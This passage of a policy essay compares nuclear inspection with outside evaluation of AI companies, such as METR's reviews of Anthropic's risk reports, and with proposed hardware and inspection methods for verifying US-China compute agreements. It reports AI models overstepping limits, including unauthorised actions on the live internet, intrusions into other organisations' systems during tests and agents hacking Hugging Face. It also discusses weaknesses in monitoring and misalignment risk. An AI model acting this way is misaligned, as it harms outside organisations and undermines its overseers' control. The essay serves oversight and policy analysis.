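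Supporters of the attacks on Iran can reply that destroying an enrichment plant is worth more than inspecting it. The strikes wrecked or badly damaged all three plants known to be operating, and a country with no working centrifuges cannot enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade, however well it hides the material. Whether this was worth the loss of inspections depends on whether Iran has other centrifuges, which nobody outside Iran can now check. There is also a precedent from 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that the IAEA was inspecting and Iraq responded by expanding the secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years later.

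The closest monitoring of Iran began without a military attack. The government accepted the 2015 nuclear deal after years of sanctions, with an American threat of force in the background, because it expected the sanctions to end. Inspectors' access started to shrink after the United States withdrew the sanctions relief while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

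## AI companies that choose what outside evaluators see

Nearly all outside evaluation of AI so far has been voluntary, so a company that no longer wants an outside evaluator can usually just stop inviting it. Iran, by contrast, passed a law before it suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors.

An evaluation normally starts when a company asks a specialist organisation to test a model before release, or to check its own assessment of the model's risks. The two sides must then negotiate what the evaluator can access and who controls publication. With access only to the model, an evaluator can learn how it behaves in the tests someone thought to run. To judge how the company trained the model, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved, the evaluator also needs internal documents, records of the model's activity and conversations with staff.

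METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the longest public record of any outside evaluator. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations. Companies do, however, give it free access to their models.

When METR finds a problem, it can tell legislators and, if its terms allow, publish the finding, but it cannot stop a training run or delay a release. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. The review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result.

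### Government testers

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models by agreement with the companies. The first American agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. The British government's 2025 memoranda with the same two companies are not legally binding. None of these agreements lets either government block a release.

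Government testers have two advantages over METR: taxpayers fund them, and they can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no nonprofit has. They can also publish what happens in their own tests. On 4 August 2026 the British institute reported that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its cybersecurity testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts. The public did not have to rely on Anthropic to disclose this. But the institute saw the incident only because it was running the test, and it has no similar view of what models do inside the company.

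### METR's review of the August risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that it would very likely have noticed any severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior. It also claimed that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

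Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had less information than METR's earlier reviewers, although Anthropic's models had become more capable since those reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, written answers and staff interviews. For a review in March 2026, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

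Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. Limited capabilities give little assurance about later models, since capabilities are what Anthropic is working hardest to increase.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If the methods would probably produce a "low" rating whether or not the risk was higher, that rating is weak evidence that the risk is low.

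The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favor, given how critical the review was. But when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews the company chooses not to block.

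### Conclusions without the evidence

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

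Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Arms inspectors can limit this kind of exposure by X-raying a missile canister at low resolution, which still lets them identify the missile. That is harder here because the evidence for METR's finding may also be the information that Anthropic wants to keep secret.

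Secrecy also affected a published figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the estimates in the public and private versions of the August report of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In the public version, AI was accelerating it significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

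A reader of the public wording would hardly have guessed how close the figure was, though the wording was not false and Anthropic had reasons to suspect its estimate was too high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

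### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. By 15 October six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Under the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can criticize these redactions publicly without revealing what they hide.

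These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Other evaluators still have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

| Evaluation in 2026 | What the evaluator sees | Company's power over publication |
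|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction |
| METR's research speed-up assessment, November | Private risk report, internal data, staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information |
| METR's embedded team, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio's review, under way in October | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Approval required |

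Closer access creates a security problem because evaluators who work with several companies could carry secrets between them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models, and that outsiders had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with employee-level access to a leading AI company will be a more attractive target.

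Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial independence from the company as one of an evaluator's requirements. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture resembles the one in Gujarat before the experiment, when plants chose and paid their auditors.

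### Incidents that companies had to find themselves

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environment, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did in each run.

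That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked and noticed only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic had Claude, its own model, review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made the January incident public on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened.

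Anthropic found the January incident itself, but might not have found it then if it had not had to prepare material for METR. An outside review can thus improve self-reporting before the reviewer has read anything. However, nobody outside Anthropic could have searched those transcripts, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the search to check that there were only four.

A company that reports an incident also gets to explain it first. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back. By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing them to both poor operational security and problems with the models' alignment. The change matters because a badly configured test is easier to fix than a misaligned model.

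OpenAI called in METR after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This was far more than the October review of Anthropic had. But the inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, and it left out earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. METR could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did in those weeks but very little about how well the company responded.

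### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't give the state the right to send inspectors, but it does protect employees who report serious dangers. That protection may be more useful than the fines, because an employee can reveal what a company has not disclosed, much as a defector did in Iraq.

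New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty that small works only if the gain from breaking the rule is also very small. Delaying a major release for even a few days could easily cost more than the fine, so deterrence would have to come mostly from bad publicity.

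Neither law would necessarily have revealed the 2026 incidents sooner. Their deadlines depend on the developer knowing about an incident, and Anthropic did not know about the January case until August. Most of California's categories of critical incident also require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so unauthorised access to computers may not count.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits become mandatory in 2028, but their value will depend on who picks the auditors, who pays them and what they may see.

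The European Union has the strongest powers over access. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

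A company can still avoid the Act by keeping a model off the European market, but it would lose European customers. Models that a company uses only internally may also fall outside the Act. Anthropic's August report covered one such model, which the company calls Model 2 and has no plans to release.

A government can also use older powers to compel disclosure. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A company can contest a subpoena, but it cannot simply decline it as it could decline a visit from METR. However, the FTC investigates whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. For a first deception, it usually obtains an order to stop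 and can seek fines only if the company breaks the order. The investigation could also make companies less forthcoming, because the FTC might later call any voluntary statement about safety deceptive.

### How voluntary access has worked so far

Voluntary access has been quick to arrange. METR's team was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei promised access, while the first audits in Illinois will not happen until 2028. The reviews were slower. METR's October review appeared three months after the period it covered, and by then METR had published an evaluation of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

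Some evidence also supports the claim that voluntary arrangements encourage candour. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against helping people build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other embarrassing admissions, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and that unrestricted agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A company determined to look good would have left these out. But the public version of the report was less informative about the research speed-up than the private version, so candour about some subjects does not guarantee candour about others.

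The strongest argument for the present system is the evaluators' expertise. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Few government offices could have done this work, and companies may be more willing to show their defences to specialists they trust than to a regulator who can fine them.

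Critics object that this kind of trust compromises the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that it has these ties and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections would have to withdraw from an audit.

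METR has criticized Anthropic's work despite those ties, telling the company that one report did not support its conclusion and that another was far from adequate. But in both of its reviews of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic's central finding of low risk, which may have been correct. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use, which is when Anthropic's power to end the arrangement would matter most.

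Amodei defends his company's record by pointing to steps that cost it money, such as withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026. He has also argued that the government should have the power to block model releases, so even a leading defender of voluntary action does not think such action is enough. Under the Trump administration, the federal government has mostly encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves.

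Selection, in which companies decide whether and how they are evaluated, is harder to correct than evaluators' dependence on those companies. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of companies' risk reports, all concerning Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in early 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR cautioned that it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability. The partners METR lists for such pilots do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. The public has therefore learned the most about the failings of Anthropic, which invited the most scrutiny, and ranking companies by their known failings would penalize it for doing so.

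## Technical proposals for verifying AI agreements, and the consent each needs

METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it, but an agreement between governments would need evidence that each side could check, including evidence about companies that would rather not take part. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to get this evidence, from sensors in data centres to interviews with engineers. The proposals differ greatly in how much the inspected government must permit.

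*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a useful test case in which neither the United States nor China could carry out a training run above a set amount of compute on specified kinds of chip without declaring it in advance and letting the other monitor it. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and request access if it found discrepancies.

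This agreement would only give each side warning of the other's largest projects, without limiting how powerful a model either could build. Daley thinks both sides might want that if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. A government that did expect this would gain from surprise and have little reason to join. Daley assumes that the shared interest exists and asks whether verification could then work.

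### What the secretariat would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that a developer produced its declared models in the way it says, that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, that known data centres are doing no unexplained work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A party that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks, so strength in the other three would not make up for it. Daley's agreement sets no safety standard for models, so it depends mostly on the tasks other than checking their properties.

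The secretariat can check known data centres by accounting for how their chips' time was used. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip achieves in training. A training run at the limit then takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the secretariat can account for 80% of them, the remaining 43 million are too few for an undeclared run at the limit. But if four such data centres each leave 20% unexplained, the total is 173 million chip-hours, enough for two such runs, so the secretariat has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across a whole country.

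*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the permission they need. A state can use some without the other side's approval, others require the suspected state to grant access, and the rest require rules about chip design that manufacturers would have to follow. These categories cover the permission needed to start monitoring, but a government can also restrict or end it later, so it matters what a mechanism leaves behind if that happens.

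### Security features in chips

Some recent AI chips support *confidential computing*, which encrypts data so that outsiders can't read them even while the chip is processing them. These chips can also produce signed proof of which software is running. Under Daley's agreement, chips could keep signed logs of their activity, and the secretariat could check the logs without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But it has unsolved technical problems, some existing chips might need replacing, and each government would have to trust chips that the other side's companies may have designed.

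A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because network delays can also cause it. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, so the test is reliable only if that key is well protected.

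In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart expected secure location checks of this kind to be at least two years away. A commercial version, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, now covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (30 November 2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts. Nvidia built the tool to catch smugglers, and a government with its own engineers and unlimited physical access to the chips is a much harder opponent.

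### Devices attached to chips and networks

Monitors could instead attach separate devices to chips that are already in use. A *network tap* copies the data that pass between chips. Large training runs require thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so this traffic reveals a lot about what a cluster is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the traffic, which are short codes that would no longer match if someone changed the data. A verifier could later use them to check the developer's account of its work. The method supplies only raw evidence, so someone else would have to judge whether the work complied with the rules. The fingerprints would also provide no information about undeclared chips elsewhere.

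*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, leaves two engineering questions unresolved. It is unclear whether the optical signals inside a cluster would need amplifying after a tap splits them, and whether manufacturers could produce fast enough taps in time. As a first step, the paper proposes a demonstration on a system that only runs finished models.

Simpler sensors could measure a cluster's power consumption to estimate how much computing took place, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would reliably distinguish training from other work if a government tried to hide the difference. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. They could still answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently join a large training run. This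 would require physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to code. In Daley's agreement, both countries could apply these connection limits to the chips that serve customers and monitor the rest more closely.

### Recomputing samples of the work

A verifier can also check a developer's records by repeating part of the training. During the original run, the developer saves the model's state at intervals and commits to a fingerprint of each saved state. The verifier later picks an interval at random, starts from the state saved at its beginning, runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the result with the next saved state.

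The verifier needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If 2% of the stretches in the record are false and the verifier rechecks 100 chosen at random, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one false stretch. This holds whether the record has 10,000 stretches or a million, so the share that must be rechecked shrinks as runs grow. If only 0.1% of the stretches are false, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore better at exposing a large undeclared run than a small irregularity, which suits Daley's agreement. These figures assume that a recheck always detects a false stretch, but Baker and colleagues list better tests for falsified code and data among the open research problems.

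Recomputation needs the model, data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and secured, so that neither can take out anything except the result. Nobody has yet built one that two rival governments trust.

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for such a cluster. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or data. But IFP calls methods that rely on cryptography alone "egregiously expensive" for AI. Both can be right, because a proof about one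 event requires much less computation than a proof about months of training.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system the firm is building that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to break the verification mechanisms. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Both trials are much smaller than the clusters that Daley's agreement would cover.

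### Inspectors, staff and intelligence

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips, compare a random sample with a registry and install cameras to show if anyone moved the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspection as deployable now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Without special tools, even an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing.

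Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for immature technology. If no device can reliably show what a group of chips is doing, the parties could agree to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort for monitored sites. It would be reliable, but the owner would have to consent to much more than a location check, since shutdown takes away the use of the chips. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work.

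Staff are another source of evidence, because a large training run involves many people. Interviews require the inspected government to let its engineers talk to foreigners, preferably without an official in the room. A whistleblower can pass on information without the government's permission, but needs a safe way to do it. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in. In 2016 three of them helped to expose the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. But they reported to their own country's authorities, whereas an engineer who reported a secret project to a rival power might be prosecuted for espionage. A treaty could require both countries to protect such whistleblowers, though each would then have to protect people who exposed its own violations.

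Unilateral intelligence could draw on electricity use, customs records and large purchases as well as satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. At the rate assumed above, 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so breaking Daley's agreement with one hidden site of that size would be slow today. The danger would grow if chips became faster, several small sites were used together, or better methods made smaller runs equally useful.

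The table compares the mechanisms as they would apply to Daley's agreement.

| Mechanism | What it can detect | Permission needed | What it exposes | State of development, late 2026 | What remains after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Activity and rough location of known chips | Use of suitable chips and continued reporting | Location and work patterns | Commercial products, unproven against states | Signed records up to that date |
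| Network taps | Undeclared work in a known cluster | Installation and continued connection | Traffic that may include the model | Small pilots | Stored fingerprints |
| Power sensors | Rough amount of computing | Installation inside the site | Capacity and work schedules | Research | Past readings |
| Recomputation | False records of declared work | Use of models, data and code in a trusted cluster | The same secrets, if the cluster leaks | Small pilots | A checked history, nothing about new work |
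| On-site inspectors | Missing or undeclared chips at known sites | Repeated entry | Site layout, capacity and suppliers | Usable now | An inventory that soon goes out of date |
| Interviews | Undeclared work known to staff | Access to staff | Anything staff let slip | Usable now, effect uncertain | Past testimony |
| Whistleblowers | Undeclared work known to staff | None to receive a report, but protection depends on law | Anything they choose to reveal | Usable now, effect uncertain | Further reports, at greater risk |
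| Unilateral intelligence | Large sites, purchases and power use | None | Whatever the other side can find | In use | Continued collection, with no declarations to compare |

If one side withdrew, the other could still look for large data centres but would lose most of its evidence about what the chips inside were doing. The withdrawal would be a warning, as Egypt's removal of the UN force from Sinai was in 1967. Nuclear inspectors who return after a gap can at least try to account for the uranium, but returning AI monitors could not work out what the chips had done in their absence, because chips keep no lasting record of past work unless someone sets them up to do so. A finished model can also be copied elsewhere in hours.

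### How soon these methods could work

Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. They found that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. Others would require large investments, but verifying rules on AI development in data centres appeared possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

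Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from published research and 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification: features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and intelligence. They treat recomputation as part of the sensor layer and satellite images as a supplement. The layers are largely independent, and each could in principle verify compliance by itself. For now, however, they expect that a determined state could get round all the layers that depend on devices. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The study covers only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

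Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted action after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to evade detection. They judge that most of the methods they review are years from use. A secure processor fitted beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. Two years after they wrote, researchers are testing single racks, so the main obstacle to a quick start is probably still the amount of effort rather than a missing scientific discovery.

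These are judgments about feasibility, and no rival states have yet used a complete system. The closest working model is nuclear verification. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. The agency relies on cross-checking states' declarations, inspectors' findings and other sources, so an error or a lie in one may show up as a conflict with another.

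Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail, and they become less feasible as they need more consent. Researchers could build a public database of AI news, research and chip shipments without anyone's consent. Fuller voluntary reporting would need the companies' cooperation. A complete list of the hardware in every data centre, the equivalent of a nuclear plant's inventory, would need a central body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists. Daley's agreement would need that list, because the secretariat has to know how many chip-hours each side has before it can look for gaps.

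*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, brought together Chinese and Western researchers. It describes three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspections seem to belong to the first, cryptographic checks to the second, and secure chips to the third. Researchers from both countries signed the paper, which presents these approaches only as possibilities that need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

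### Chips that report and chips that refuse

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building much of this into a single device, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, simpler processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this *guarantee processor*, which can encrypt the data and produce signed statements about what the chip has done. It can also be set to block work that breaks a set of rules.

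*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares agreements built on chips that only report with agreements built on chips that enforce the rules. With reporting alone, a state can break the rules at any time, but the others will soon know and can respond, most simply by ceasing to comply themselves. With enforcement, the chips might not work in a training run above the limit unless the run carried a valid declaration. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the participating states, or a large share of them.

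Under the second option, governments give much of their consent when the chips are installed. A government that later announced its withdrawal from the treaty would still have locked chips. To escape the controls, it would have to defeat the enclosures, at the risk of disabling the chips, or make new chips without the controls. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state with its own chip industry could leave gradually by making new chips, which would give the other parties time to react.

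Some continuing consent would still be necessary. The chips would sit on the government's own territory, and Aarne and Petrie do not trust the enclosures to resist attack indefinitely without inspection. Somebody would also have to monitor chip factories and search for unregistered chips. New kinds of AI would require new rules, and any participant could veto them if approval had to be unanimous.

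Governments would also find it harder to agree on installation, because they would be giving up future freedom before knowing how AI would develop. Installation would take time, and a country that converted its chips faster than its rival would be bound while the rival remained free. Walter described the same problem for rebels who disarm first. Both countries could convert in small matching steps, but they would need ordinary inspections to confirm each step.

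Chips that only report may make an agreement more stable than chips that enforce it. If one side cheats, the other can immediately stop complying too, so the cheater gains a smaller head start. With enforcing chips, a state that secretly found a flaw could remove the limits on its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. It could also refuse to sign any fix. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make enforcing chips unacceptable to important states. They think enforcement would be safer in one case, when even a very short violation could bring a decisive advantage or a disaster.

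They also estimate when a state would prefer an agreement to a race. In their simple model, a state complies if winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, defecting first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe in a race is at least about 10%. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If the present balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, then defecting has an expected value of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11% reduces this to about 1, the value of the present balance. But if a government thinks winning is worth three times the present balance, the risk must be at least about 56% before it prefers the agreement. The result therefore depends heavily on how much governments value winning, which cannot be measured by monitoring chips.

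Daley's agreement needs only the reporting version, because its purpose is to give warning. A blocking function would also protect against a sudden undeclared run, but it would give each government reason to fear losing control of its computers.

### China's objections to tracking and remote shutdown

China has already raised this fear about American chips. China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over concerns that someone could track the company's H20 chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia said its chips have no such "backdoors". Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American experts' view that the technology was mature. Fudan University has also described Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors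 in connection with later chip deals.

China's concern is reasonable even without a hidden backdoor, because it could expect any control it accepted on American terms to become compulsory later. Nvidia's location check began as optional and is becoming a requirement for some customers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the check, before its release, as software that customers could choose to install. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and notify the American government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

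If remote shutdown worked through monthly electronic licences, a chip owner could not withdraw consent to monitoring and keep using the chips. But their use would also depend on the continuing consent of the government issuing the licences, which could withhold them during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. The United States would be very unlikely to accept Chinese control over its data centres on these terms. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would help only if neither government could dominate the other parties.

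The parties also need to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie propose that both sides review an open design together and have to justify every choice. Alternatively, every chip could carry two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and lock if their outputs disagreed. Each side would then need to trust only its own processor, though both would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. The duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from around 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Aarne and Petrie also propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If one device in 1,000 were tested, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

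American export policy makes plans that rely on American chips less useful. Nvidia's revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero by August 2026, so features in its new chips would reveal little about most of what China now installs. Taps and sensors that work with any manufacturer's chips would suit Daley's agreement better. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would control how information moves, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

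China objects more to who controls the monitoring than to the monitoring itself. Dong, for instance, wants tamper-evident records that do not stay with the developer alone. Official talks have not gone nearly this far. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue a dialogue on AI, and that the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A state can send such notices without admitting inspectors. In the same month, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of improperly copying the abilities of American models, which China denied. American companies will probably want strong guarantees before putting their models on a jointly run computing cluster.

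### Does better verification make agreement harder?

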